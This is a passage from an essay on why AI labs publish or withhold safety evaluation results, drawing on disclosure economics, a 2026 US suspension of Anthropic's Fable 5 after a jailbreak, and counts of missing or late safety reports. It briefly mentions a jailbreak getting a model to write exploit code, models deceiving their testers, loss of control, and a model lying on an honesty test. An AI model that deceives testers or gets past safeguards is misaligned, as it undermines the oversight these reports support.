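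Labs can reduce both risks when they share evidence with only a few people. They can ask testers to sign confidentiality agreements, give them temporary accounts, or let them read documents only in a supervised room. The paper concludes that the benefits of outside testing may well outweigh its drawbacks, and notes that companies often invite it without being legally required to. These precautions don't help when a lab publishes evidence publicly. A lab that takes these risks seriously might therefore show a great deal to selected reviewers and much less to the public.

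Litigation can encourage or discourage disclosure. A published result may help someone who later sues, because it proves that the lab knew about a problem. But courts and governments also punish concealment. *No news is good news* (Marinovic and Varas, 2016) mentions that the drug company GlaxoSmithKline agreed in 2012 to plead guilty and pay $3 billion for withholding information about the heart risks of its diabetes drug Avandia. Toyota paid $1.2 billion to settle a criminal investigation into how it had handled cars that accelerated unintentionally.

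Marinovic and Varas show why such penalties may not bring about full disclosure. In their model, a company pays to prove good news, can reveal bad news for free, and risks a penalty if it hides bad news that later comes out. Once investors expect companies to disclose bad news, they start to treat silence as a good sign. Companies with moderately good news then avoid the expense of proving it, and only those that investors badly undervalue still do so. Companies with bad news sometimes reveal it and sometimes stay silent. If they all revealed it, silence would guarantee a high share price, and every company would want to stay silent. The threat of lawsuits makes silence more informative on average, but outsiders still don't see all the results.

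### One result, two audiences

Results on dangerous capabilities raise a further problem, because people disagree about whether a high score is good. If a lab publishes a high score for writing working exploits, a security company may buy the model because of it, and a government may restrict the model because of it.

Suppose the score measures hacking ability, again with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. Customers pay more for a more capable model. The government suspends any model whose ability it estimates at above 0.8, and a suspension lowers the lab's payoff by a full point. A lab that scored 0.9 would end up with a negative payoff if it published, so it stays silent. Customers and the government estimate the ability of a model with an unpublished score at about 0.43, so a lab that scored 0.3 also stays silent, because publishing would lower what customers pay. Only labs scoring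 between 0.43 and 0.8 publish.

The models with unpublished evaluations then include both the weakest and the most dangerous. About one in three of them exceeds the government's danger threshold, although their average is well below it. If the government instead assumed that every model with an unpublished evaluation exceeded the threshold and suspended it, labs with models below the threshold would publish so that their models weren't mistaken for dangerous ones.

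Labs sometimes try to address both audiences at once. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic writes that Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws more effectively than any other model, but that Fable 5, the same underlying model with stronger safeguards, offers attackers no such advantage. The second claim depends entirely on the safeguards, and in June 2026 the US government decided it could not rely on them.

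### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026 and gave Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted partners. Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to get a licence before letting any foreign national use either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes this as the first time the US government had explicitly limited the release of a frontier model. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day.

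The immediate trigger was a private report from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan write that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. Amazon told Anthropic, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also raised the matter with White House officials and the treasury secretary on 11 June. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) adds that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

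Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. According to Anthropic, it made Fable 5 identify some software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The company found that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed out of proportion to it. David Sacks, an adviser to the president, disagreed, writing in a post quoted in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model.

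The government explained little of its reasoning. Freifeld and Shepardson's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's order cited the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia might use the models. But he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). According to the Harvard Law Review, the order was an "is informed" notice, a confidential letter that tells one company it now needs an export licence. On 18 June, the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) asked for the factual basis of the decision and the technical evaluation behind it.

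Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, gave a partial answer in July when he told a congressional committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether his bureau had done that analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department unit that tests frontier models.

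### Whether published results played a part

None of these accounts describes an official relying on a score from Anthropic's published safety evaluations. The known evidence came from Amazon's private report and, if Kessler is right, from the government's own assessment. The order is therefore not a clear case of a government punishing a lab for publishing a bad result.

Anthropic's public statements about its models may still have contributed. Herrera and Nolan note that Anthropic had repeatedly described the hacking skills of its Mythos models as too dangerous for general release. Sacks used this against the company, arguing that it had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon and so could hardly call a jailbreak minor. An official told Axios that other labs' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos. But officials did not need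 Anthropic's public statements to learn what Mythos could do, since the company had worked with national security agencies on its rollout. Herrera and Nolan also cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, and that trust had already suffered over which foreign organisations had access to Mythos.

Officials also used Anthropic's candour about its safeguards against it. The company had warned at launch that making a model completely resistant to jailbreaks was probably impossible. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), an administration official complains that Anthropic knew a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. Favourable test results did not protect the company either. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, its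 British counterpart and others had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a jailbreak that worked across a wide range of tasks.

Keeping quiet would probably not have protected Anthropic, because Amazon found the jailbreak by testing a model that was already on sale. Silence protects a lab more when customers can't run the tests themselves, either because the model is still private or because the tests need access that customers don't have.

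Other labs may draw a different lesson. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, reports that Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could discourage labs from being open with the government. If labs come to believe that evidence of danger can take a product off the market overnight, disclosure will seem riskier to them, even if that belief misreads the case. Anthropic, at least, kept publishing such evidence. Less than three months later, its September system card reported how many working exploits Mythos 5.1 had written.

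When the controls ended, Anthropic promised to privately give officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to notify them of significant jailbreaks. A presidential order from early June had already called for a voluntary scheme under which labs can give the government access up to 30 days before release. Such arrangements let a lab show officials its most alarming results without showing them to attackers or competitors. They could make disclosure to the government nearly complete while the public learns no more than before.

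### Why the gaps may be small

Someone who expects full disclosure can accept this arithmetic and still argue that the numbers are small. The drawbacks of publishing keep a lab silent only if they outweigh what it would gain. A frontier lab that could lose large contracts by staying silent may not care much about the expense of writing up a test. Bertomeu and colleagues show that companies disclose more when their audience's beliefs matter more to them and the drawbacks of disclosing stay the same. For AI labs, however, some drawbacks are likely to grow with the stakes, because the secrets and attack methods behind a more powerful model are also worth more.

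Bertomeu and colleagues also dispute the common claim that any disclosure cost must produce some silence. In the examples above, the worst possible score was 0, which limited how badly customers could think of a silent lab. Suppose instead that results have no lower limit and that extremely bad ones are rare but not negligible. In one of their examples, for any below-average result, the results worse than it are on average a full unit worse. A company that stayed silent with such a result would lose a full unit in the audience's estimate, so every company would disclose if disclosure cost less than that.

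AI safety may resemble this case, since a dangerous model could do far more damage than a mediocre one. A customer who took that possibility seriously would punish silence harshly. But much of the damage from a catastrophe would fall on other people, and the customer may not take that damage into account when choosing a supplier. Bertomeu and colleagues also consider partial disclosure more plausible than full disclosure when both are stable outcomes, because companies that benefit from silence can give the audience a believable innocent reason for it.

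Doubt about whether a lab has results to disclose looks easier to remove. Labs can announce tests in advance, and outside assessors can confirm that the tests took place. If this raises customers' confidence that a result exists from 90% to 99%, the share of results that labs withhold falls from 24% to 9%. Government testing before release gives officials the same confidence, but it gives the public that confidence only if someone announces that the tests happened.

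Announcing tests in advance works only for dangers that somebody has already thought to test for. An experiment that a lab's researchers devise halfway through training won't have been announced. If outsiders don't suspect that it took place, the lab can withhold almost any result that is worse than they already assume.

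## The case that only law can make disclosure complete

A government can demand a lab's records, question its staff under oath and punish anyone who refuses, while customers can only guess whether a silent lab is hiding a result. Some people think only this kind of power can make disclosure complete. They argue that even very sceptical customers care about only part of what a safety result is worth, so market pressure won't lead labs to disclose everything. The main objection is that a duty to publish test results can lead labs to run fewer tests.

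### Benefits that a lab doesn't collect

Suppose publishing a result costs a lab $10 million, mostly in lost trade secrets, and brings in $6 million in sales. It also saves other labs $3 million of research and saves the public $5 million in expected damage. The total benefit of $14 million exceeds the cost, but the lab would lose $4 million, so it doesn't publish. Economists call the $8 million that goes to everyone else an externality. More suspicious customers might raise the $6 million, but as customers they have little reason to consider the benefits to strangers. Jovanovic's advice against compelling disclosure came from a model that leaves out such benefits.

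*Forcing Firms to Talk* (Admati and Pfleiderer, 2000) analyses this problem for companies that raise money from investors. In its model, which Smith sets out in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 4*, two owners each want to sell a firm to a buyer who values it more. Buyers worry that an owner who is keen to sell knows something bad, and the owner can ease that worry by paying for more precise public information. The two firms' values are related, so the information also helps buyers judge the other firm. The owner ignores that benefit because, as Pfleiderer says in Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Corporate Disclosure*, "I don't get paid for the benefit I'm creating for someone else."

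Safety findings spill over between AI labs in a similar way because their models are alike. If one lab discovers that a common training method teaches models to deceive their testers, every lab that uses the method learns something about its own product.

In Admati and Pfleiderer's model, a minimum standard of precision or a subsidy sometimes improves on voluntary disclosure and sometimes doesn't. A minimum helps when firms could settle on either a high or a low level of precision, because it can rule out the low one. But the right amount of disclosure depends heavily on its cost and on how closely the firms are related. Admati and Pfleiderer doubted that one rule could suit every industry or country, and thought such a rule might do more harm than having none.

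Externalities can also lead to too much disclosure. Smith describes a 1989 model by Fishman and Hagerty in which investors have time to study only one firm. Each firm publishes more to draw attention away from the others, and together they publish more than is worthwhile. People who have to choose between several 200-page system cards may face a similar problem.

A law could help those readers by making results comparable. Smith notes that a common language has value that individual firms may not take into account. A lab that has built its own tests and risk thresholds gains little by switching to a rival's, and may prefer that nobody can compare their scores. But a customer choosing between two models learns little if each lab uses a different test, even if both report their results candidly.

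### The argument for public evidence about AI

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) makes a similar case about loss of control, the danger that AI systems escape human direction. Cotra, who works at the outside evaluator METR but writes in a personal capacity, thinks companies' claims about this risk are too vague to verify or disprove. She wants companies and outside investigators to produce much more concrete evidence and publish as much of it as possible.

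Her first reason is that labs learn from one another mainly through public documents, since sharing details privately with a competitor is socially and legally difficult. Researchers at AI companies tell her they read rivals' system cards and risk reports for practical help with training and monitoring, but seldom find enough detail to copy a method. Such learning is the spillover that Admati and Pfleiderer describe, and a lab has a commercial reason to omit the details its rivals could use.

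Cotra also wants scientists outside the companies to help set safety standards. Catastrophic loss of control would harm them too, but they gain much less than company employees from moving fast, so she expects them to strike a different balance between safety and speed. Published evidence would also let other scientists judge the evaluators, making it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one.

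Cotra argues for shared technical standards, enforced uniformly across the industry and internationally. A legal duty to publish test results would go further, though it is hard to see who could enforce standards on an unwilling lab without some legal power. She does not expect complete disclosure, and accepts that investigators will have to redact some intellectual property. When METR reported on an incident at OpenAI, it described its methods but withheld its prompts and code.

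### How a duty to publish can reduce testing

All of this assumes there are results to publish. Matthews and Postlewaite (1984) showed in *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure* that a duty to disclose can leave customers knowing less, because a seller can avoid the duty by not testing.

Suppose a lab can again score 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100, with each score equally likely, but doesn't know its score until it runs a test, which is free. Each point in customers' rating earns the lab $1 million, and a lab with a rating of 20 also loses $20 million because its largest customer leaves.

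Suppose first that the law makes labs publish every test they run. Customers then assume that a silent lab hasn't tested, since hiding a result would be illegal. They give its model the average rating, 60, and the lab earns $60 million. If the lab ran the test, it would earn $0, $40 million, $60 million, $80 million or $100 million, which averages $56 million. The lab does better by not testing, so nobody, including the lab, finds out how safe its model is.

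Now suppose the law lets labs withhold results. If customers still rated silent labs at 60, a lab could test in secret, publish a score of 80 or 100, hide anything lower, and earn $72 million on average. Customers can work this out, so they lower their rating of silent labs, and unraveling proceeds as before until that rating reaches 20. Every lab then tests, and customers know every score.

| Legal rule | What the lab does | What customers learn | Lab's average income |
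|---|---|---|---|
| Publish any test it runs | Doesn't test | Nothing | $60 million |
| Free to withhold results | Tests, and discloses all but the worst score | Every score | $56 million |
| Run the test and publish it | Tests and publishes | Every score | $56 million |

The lab earns most when the law requires it to publish, because the requirement protects it from suspicion. A lab could therefore support such a law for reasons that have little to do with openness.

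The example works only if bad news costs a lab more than good news earns it. Without the $20 million loss, a lab under the duty to publish would earn $60 million on average whether it tested or not. If a high score won the lab a large new contract, it would test despite the duty. The example also assumes that testing is free and that customers know this, so they never accept "we didn't test" as an innocent explanation.

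### When testing is expensive

*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) studies firms that have to pay to find out how much harm their products do, some more than others. A firm that stays silent may therefore not know its product's risks, so when disclosure is voluntary, unraveling stops before every informed firm has disclosed.

Suppose again that scores run from 0 to 1, and that half the labs can test at a cost of 0.05, while testing costs the rest too much to be worthwhile. If labs may withhold results, all the labs in the first half test, because the chance of a good result to publish is worth about 0.17 to each of them. They publish only scores above 0.41, as in the earlier case where half the labs held a result, so customers see results from just 29% of labs, all of them favourable.

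If labs have to publish whatever they find, a test costs a lab 0.05 and leaves its expected rating at 0.5, the same as if it hadn't tested, so labs don't test. Customers see no results, but their ratings are at least right on average. When labs could hide bad scores, customers rated every silent lab at 0.41. That was too low for untested labs, which average 0.5, and much too high for labs hiding a result, which average 0.21.

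In Polinsky and Shavell's full model, a firm that must publish its results still gains something from testing, because it can set a better price once it knows the risk. But it tests less than it would if it could stay silent, and society may be better off under either rule. Letting firms withhold results has one advantage in the model, which is that more good news reaches customers. That is a weak reason to let AI labs withhold results, because outsiders most need the bad news about dangerous AI.

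A lab that withholds a bad result still learns from it and may be able to fix the problem. In *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, Bar-Gill and Porat (2017) find that the case for letting sellers withhold results is stronger when a seller can use what it learns to improve the product before the sale. If a hidden test leads a lab to repair its safeguards, that is better than the lab never running the test.

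Shavell's earlier paper, *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (1994), concluded that sellers who can stay silent spend too much on gathering information, and that a duty to disclose is better for society. As Bar-Gill and Porat explain, this result assumes that the seller has all the bargaining power and that seller and buyer start out equally informed. But a lab can't charge strangers for protecting them, so it may test too little even when its customers pay well for safety. This externality makes people want a duty to publish, but it also increases the harm if that duty discourages testing.

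Bar-Gill and Porat drop the assumption that both sides start out equally informed. Their example is a homeowner who suspects that water under the house threatens its foundations. If the law makes sellers disclose a surveyor's findings, this owner won't hire a surveyor, hoping that buyers will take the house for an ordinary one. Owners who are confident that their land is dry hire surveyors even when there is little point. Like the worried owner, a lab that has seen hints of deception in its model has the strongest reason not to investigate further, even though its investigation would be the most useful.

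Even so, a duty to disclose does better than freedom to withhold in their basic model, and stops doing better only under some of the complications they add. They also consider, as a compromise, requiring the seller to disclose after the sale. This discourages investigation less than a duty to disclose beforehand, and the buyer still learns about the problem in time to act on it. Customers often use an AI model for months, so a late report could still help them.

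Labs might also respond to a duty to disclose by testing less carefully. Miwa (2016), in *Welfare Effects of Endogenous Information Acquisition and Disclosure in Duopoly Markets*, finds that firms gather less precise information when they have to share it with a rival. The paper covers information about market demand rather than safety, but a lab could similarly shorten a test or give it to a smaller team.

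The objection probably matters least for routine evaluations. A lab needs to know whether its filters work before it sells a model, and it measures many dangerous abilities while improving useful ones. It can more easily put off an open-ended investigation of a worrying hint.

### Requiring the tests as well

Supporters of regulation can answer that the law should require the tests too. In the example above, this produces the same results as unraveling without relying on customers being suspicious. Polinsky and Shavell agree that if a government could perfectly control what firms investigate, it should make them disclose what they find. But they doubt that regulators know enough to exercise that control.

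Their examples come from American product rules. Bicycle makers must test their brakes for a 150-pound rider, but not for a heavier one, and don't have to test how long the brake cables last. Mattress makers must test whether a mattress resists a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether its smoke is poisonous. A manufacturer can comply fully and still know nothing about these other dangers.

A law on AI testing would need a list of tests, and labs are a poor choice to write it. *Test Design* finds that when sellers choose what information to provide, simple pass-or-fail tests are likely to dominate, and that a planner could do better by raising the standard for passing. The list would also need frequent revision. Anthropic has already dropped several tests because its models had become too capable for them, and a law that named those tests would now compel labs to publish scores from which readers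 would learn very little.

The law would also need a standard of effort, because a lab can run a required test badly. It would have to specify whether the lab tests a version of the model without refusals, how many attempts the model gets, which tools it can use, and how long testers spend attacking the safeguards. If the law only required labs to "test safeguards", an afternoon's work would satisfy it as fully as the 74 hours that Trajectory Labs spent on Fable 5.1. A fixed number of hours would be easy to enforce, but labs might stop once they reached it.

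Lawmakers could cover dangers missing from the list by requiring labs to report anything alarming that their staff discover, but labs would then again have a reason not to look. Lawmakers would also need a way to detect violations. Polinsky and Shavell assume that a government's legal powers let it find out, at least some of the time, whether a firm holds a result, but investigators still have to know what to ask.

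Heavier penalties for hiding results may not increase disclosure. *Damages and Materiality* (2024) discusses a 2017 result by Dye that higher damages can reduce voluntary disclosure. In the paper's own model, where managers receive private news at random times between mandatory reports, stronger penalties can lead firms to become candid sooner if the legal settings are neither too strict nor too lax.

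Strict liability would instead make a firm pay for all the harm its product causes, even if it was careful. Polinsky and Shavell show that customers who expect full compensation no longer need to know the risk, so it makes no difference whether the firm has to disclose it. The firm still wants to know the risk, because it affects costs and therefore prices. But this works only if victims can collect. A lab couldn't compensate everyone after a catastrophe, and the people most at risk would still want to see the test results beforehand.

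### Disclosure to keep a law away

The threat of a law can also affect disclosure. *Disclosure policy choices under regulatory threat* (Suijs and Wielhouwer, 2019) models two firms that compete for one investor's money and a regulator who could force them both to disclose everything. The regulator imposes the rule only if the investor would gain more from it than it would cost to enforce. The firms can prevent the rule by publishing enough that it is no longer worth the cost.

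Suppose each of two firms has a 40% chance of tripling an investor's money and otherwise loses it all, and the investor can instead keep the money safe and earn nothing. For each dollar invested, the investor gets back $1.20 on average if the firms' reports are uninformative and $2.28 if they are perfectly accurate. If the rule would cost 50 cents per dollar invested, the firms can prevent it by raising the average return to $1.78. One firm can do this alone by issuing reports that are right 90% of the time, while the other reveals nothing. If the rule would cost 90 cents, reports that are right 62.5% of the time would be enough. A law that is cheaper to enforce therefore leads firms to disclose more, even if it never passes.

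The firm that discloses does worse than the one that reveals nothing, because its reports are often unfavorable and the investor then gives the money to its rival. In the 50-cent case, it attracts the investment 42% of the time and its rival 58%. Each firm would rather let the other satisfy the regulator, so voluntary disclosure may fail even though both prefer it to a law. When success is more likely than failure, the firm that discloses can do better than its rival and may disclose everything. Investors are then better off with the threat of a law than with the law itself, because nobody has to pay for enforcement.

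Suijs and Wielhouwer give several examples of companies that disclosed too little to satisfy regulators. American companies published more about their environmental liabilities in the early 1990s, when the Securities and Exchange Commission threatened to act, but still not enough, and further rules followed in 1996. In 2007, a former head of the commission warned hedge funds that the government would regulate them if they didn't regulate themselves, but they failed to prevent new rules in the United States and Europe. Dutch property funds tried for five years to agree on disclosure standards, with a regulator insisting that at least 75% of them take part, but failed.

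The threat of law also makes it harder to interpret what companies publish voluntarily. Many American companies disclosed financial information before the securities acts of 1933 and 1934. Some economists treat this as evidence that the market was working and the acts were unnecessary. Others think the companies were trying to avoid stricter requirements.

The same doubt applies to AI, because labs published many of their detailed system cards while lawmakers were considering whether to require such reports. The cards may therefore be an attempt to deter regulation rather than evidence of unraveling. If labs mainly want to deter regulation, a few large ones should do most of the disclosing, and they should publish less when the threat recedes. If they disclose mainly because customers want it, a weaker threat of regulation should make little difference.

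Anthropic fits the deterrence theory poorly, since it publicly asked for a transparency law in 2025. But a lab that already publishes a lot also has a commercial reason to want such a law, which would make its less open rivals do the same.

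## Whether silence is noticed and penalised

In Grossman's model, buyers distrust a silent seller from the start, even if nobody has ever cheated them. Real people are often more trusting, both in laboratory games and when they choose a film. Outsiders notice and complain when an AI lab fails to publish a safety report, but there is little sign that labs have lost customers or contracts as a result.

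### What players infer from silence

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment based on the disclosure game. One player, the sender, sees a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and either shows it to another player, the receiver, or shows nothing. The sender can't lie. The receiver then guesses the number. The receiver earns more the closer the guess is, while the sender earns more the higher the guess is, whatever the number.

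If unraveling were complete, senders would show every number except perhaps 1, and receivers who saw nothing would guess 1. In the experiment, senders showed high numbers and withheld low ones, but many receivers weren't suspicious enough when they saw nothing. How much senders withheld depended closely on what they expected receivers to guess, and on average those expectations were right.

A small example shows why receivers can keep overestimating hidden numbers. Suppose senders hide 1s and 2s and show everything else, so hidden numbers average 1.5. If receivers guess 2, a sender with a 1 gains a point by hiding it and a sender with a 2 loses nothing, so neither has a reason to change. If receivers guessed 1.5, senders with a 2 would start showing it, and receivers would soon learn that a hidden number is always 1.

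Senders came closer to full disclosure when players got repeated feedback. A receiver who learns the secret number after every round soon sees that silence usually meant a low number. Without that feedback, many receivers remained too trusting of silent senders.

AI customers get very little feedback of this kind. They learn what a lab withheld only if a leak, a lawsuit or an outside test exposes it, and each customer buys from only a few labs. The little feedback they get may also mislead them. If a system card comes out a month late and contains ordinary results, readers may conclude that delays are harmless, but they never see what was in the reports that weren't published. But a bank choosing an AI supplier has far more at stake than a player in an experiment, and can pay someone to ask what is missing.

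### How a few trusting customers keep labs silent

It doesn't take many trusting customers to stop the unraveling. Suppose again that labs' safety scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, that publishing is free, and that everyone knows each lab has a result. A share *n* of customers rate any silent lab at 1/2, the average for all labs. The others realise that only labs below some threshold *t* stay silent, so they rate a silent lab at *t*/2. If each lab cares about its average rating, the lab exactly at the threshold does equally well either way:

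*t* = *n* × 1/2 + (1 − *n*) × *t*/2, which gives *t* = *n*/(1 + *n*).

If one customer in ten is trusting, the worst 9% of labs stay silent. If half are trusting, the worst third do, and if all are, the worst half do. Careful customers aren't fooled, but they can't force the worst labs to publish, because those labs gain more from trusting customers than they lose from careful ones.

Customers matter to a lab in proportion to what they spend, so a few large companies with sceptical purchasing departments could outweigh millions of trusting individuals. If businesses are more sceptical about safety than consumers, a lab that sells mostly to businesses should be more open than one that sells mostly to consumers.

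### Films without advance reviews

Film studios usually show a film to critics before it opens, so reviews are available by the first weekend. Sometimes a studio refuses, which is called a cold opening. Moviegoers know the studio has seen its own film, so they have less reason to give it the benefit of the doubt than they would have with an AI lab that may never have run a test.

*To Review or Not to Review?* (Brown, Camerer and Lovallo, 2012) examined 1,303 widely released films and found that cold openings, in which a film is released without advance reviews, were associated with 10 to 30% more domestic box office revenue. *Estimating Structural Models of Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchy Thinking in the Field* (Brown, Camerer and Lovallo, 2013) describes a slightly larger sample covering 2000 to 2009. In that sample, cold-opened films ranked about 32 percentile points lower with critics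 than films reviewed in advance, and audiences rated them about 1.5 points lower on a ten-point scale. Cold-opened films earned less in total, but more than reviewed films with similar ratings, budgets, advertising, stars and numbers of cinemas. This premium should not have existed if moviegoers had correctly inferred the quality of unreviewed films.

Brown and colleagues explain the premium by assuming that people think only a few steps ahead. Suppose film quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100. The least strategic moviegoers read nothing into a missing review and expect a film of average quality, 50. A studio that anticipates this withholds every film below 50 from critics. Moviegoers who realise what the studio is doing expect an unreviewed film to have a quality of 25, and those who think a step further expect even less. Unraveling requires everyone to carry this reasoning to its end.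 An early draft of *To Review or Not to Review?* estimates that moviegoers think only one or two steps ahead.

The premium may instead arise because studios withhold films that would have done well anyway. Horror and suspense films are much more common among cold openings, and their fans may not care what critics think. Brown and colleagues warn that their data don't prove that withholding reviews raises revenue, and they doubt that a critically acclaimed film would earn more without reviews. But audiences rated cold-opened films lower than the critics' scores would predict, perhaps because they had expected something better. Fans who ignored critics would have less reason to be disappointed.

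The early draft, based on 856 films, found a 15% premium at the domestic box office but none abroad or in DVD sales. The lack of a DVD premium fits the idea that withholding helps only until the information comes out, since people who wait for the DVD can read the reviews first. An AI lab may gain less from a delay than a studio does, because a film earns much of its revenue in its first weekend, while a business may use a model for months after a late system card appears.

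Studios apparently could have withheld more films from critics than they did. They withheld only about 6% between 2000 and 2005, perhaps because they expected moviegoers to be suspicious. The share rose to 18% between 2006 and 2009, and Brown and colleagues suggest that studios may have been learning how little moviegoers infer. AI labs could learn the same thing about their customers, and labs would then become less open with experience, which is the opposite of what unraveling predicts.

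### How often AI developers publish nothing

The largest count of missing safety disclosures by AI developers covers China. SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tencent, released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, says that researchers could match a published safety result to only 31 of them. Only nine models, about 1% of the total, had a result available at or before launch. The researchers found no safety disclosure for 813.

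These figures cover more than frontier models, so they may make silence look more normal than it is. The nine companies released about 95 models each, and many were probably minor versions that few labs anywhere would document separately. The count also starts in 2021, before long system cards were common, and includes no American companies for comparison.

In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute made a smaller comparison of one leading model from each of seven companies. It looked for the results of tests for dangerous capabilities, such as hacking, automating AI research and helping to make biological weapons.

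| Model | Developer | Length of report in pages | Results on dangerous capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Opus | Anthropic | 122 | Numerical results in all three areas |
| o3 | OpenAI | 31.5 | Numerical results in all three areas |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google DeepMind | 17 | Numerical results in all three areas |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 14.5 | Mentions tests on weapons and hacking, but gives no numbers |
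| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek | 22 | None |
| GLM-4 | Zhipu AI | 12.5 | None |
| Grok 3 | xAI | No model card | None |

Three of the seven companies published detailed results and three published none. If buyers had assumed the worst when results were missing, the companies at the bottom should have struggled to attract users. But DeepSeek's models drew attention around the world, as AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) notes. DeepSeek might have done even better with a safety report, but it didn't need one to succeed. That December, the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) still found major gaps in risk-assessment disclosure at xAI, Meta, DeepSeek and others.

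The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on 100 kinds of disclosure. One indicator requires a company to test a model's risks before release and publish the results on release. Many companies disclose more on other indicators when asked. In 2024, when the index team first required companies to submit reports, the companies made new information public on an average of 16.6 indicators each, Wan and colleagues write. Much of their earlier silence was therefore about facts they were willing to reveal but had had no reason to publish.

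The average score then fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. Part of the drop may come from changes to the index, because the team replaced many indicators and added companies such as DeepSeek and xAI. But Wan and colleagues also found that some companies had stopped disclosing information they used to disclose. The five Frontier Model Forum members in the index, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that big companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but gain little from a high one. This resembles the seller who proves only that a product is good enough.

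Companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored higher on the index than the rest, and IBM scored highest, with 95 out of 100. That fits the idea that business customers ask more questions. It is weaker evidence about the disclosure of safety results, because most of the index covers other subjects, such as training data, computing power and how people use the models. IBM also isn't a frontier lab, so it has fewer alarming capabilities to report.

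### Four reports that came late or not at all

Customers should find silence most suspicious when a lab that normally publishes safety results doesn't, as happened with both Google and OpenAI in the spring of 2025.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. It considered the release a preview and said a detailed technical report would follow once the 2.5 series became generally available. But people were already using the model, so calling it a preview did nothing to reduce the risk to them. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking safety commitments it made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. The letter had no legal force, and by then the model card had been out for four months. There is no public evidence that Google lost business over the delay.

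OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, and explained that the model didn't need one because it wasn't a frontier model. A lab has little reason to repeat its most demanding tests on a model that is no more capable than earlier ones, but OpenAI decided for itself which models count as frontier models, and customers could not easily check whether it had classified them correctly. Researchers and journalists criticised the omission, but again OpenAI did not visibly lose customers.

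xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 and published a model card about six weeks later. In the meantime Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to the company, said that it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. Outsiders therefore knew that results existed and that xAI hadn't published them, which is the situation in which Milgrom's buyer would assume the worst. Researchers at rival labs complained publicly. Five days after the launch, the US Department of Defense announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with xAI and three other AI companies. The department could have asked for the results in private, so the contract doesn't prove that it was indifferent to them. It does show that a lab could win a very large customer without showing the public anything.

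xAI's next steps suggest that bad news may be cheap as well. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, recounts that in August 2025 the company adopted a rule against deploying any model that lies more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a score of 71.9%. xAI argued that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. If a lab can publish a result that breaks its own rule and release the model anyway, customers who imagine a similarly bad result behind another lab's silence may not do much about it either. Unraveling needs an audience that suspects the worst and also cares about it.

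In the fourth case, on 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 for difficult problems. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's safety framework calls for new evaluations when an update materially increases performance. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks labs' safety commitments, asked whether Google had published any.

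A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro model, so the existing evaluations applied. When the group asked again, Google added that further safety evaluations it had run supported its decision to release the update. The following week it released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had a separate model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had already been running on this new model. If so, people used a frontier model for seven days without a published evaluation. The timing supports that inference but doesn't prove it.

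Without the watchdog's questions, the public might not have learned that extra tests existed. But Google could answer with a general assurance and leave out the results. Gallagher doesn't mention any customer who left or any official who acted.

Critics can also say more about a published report than a missing one. OpenAI acknowledged on page 29 of its report on GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from the same month, that its safeguards might not appear to meet the standard in the company's own framework. Gallagher and other commentators based detailed criticism on that passage. If OpenAI had published nothing, they could have complained only about the missing report. Careful readers may therefore discourage candour unless they criticise silent labs at least as harshly.

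### Chinese labs after the count

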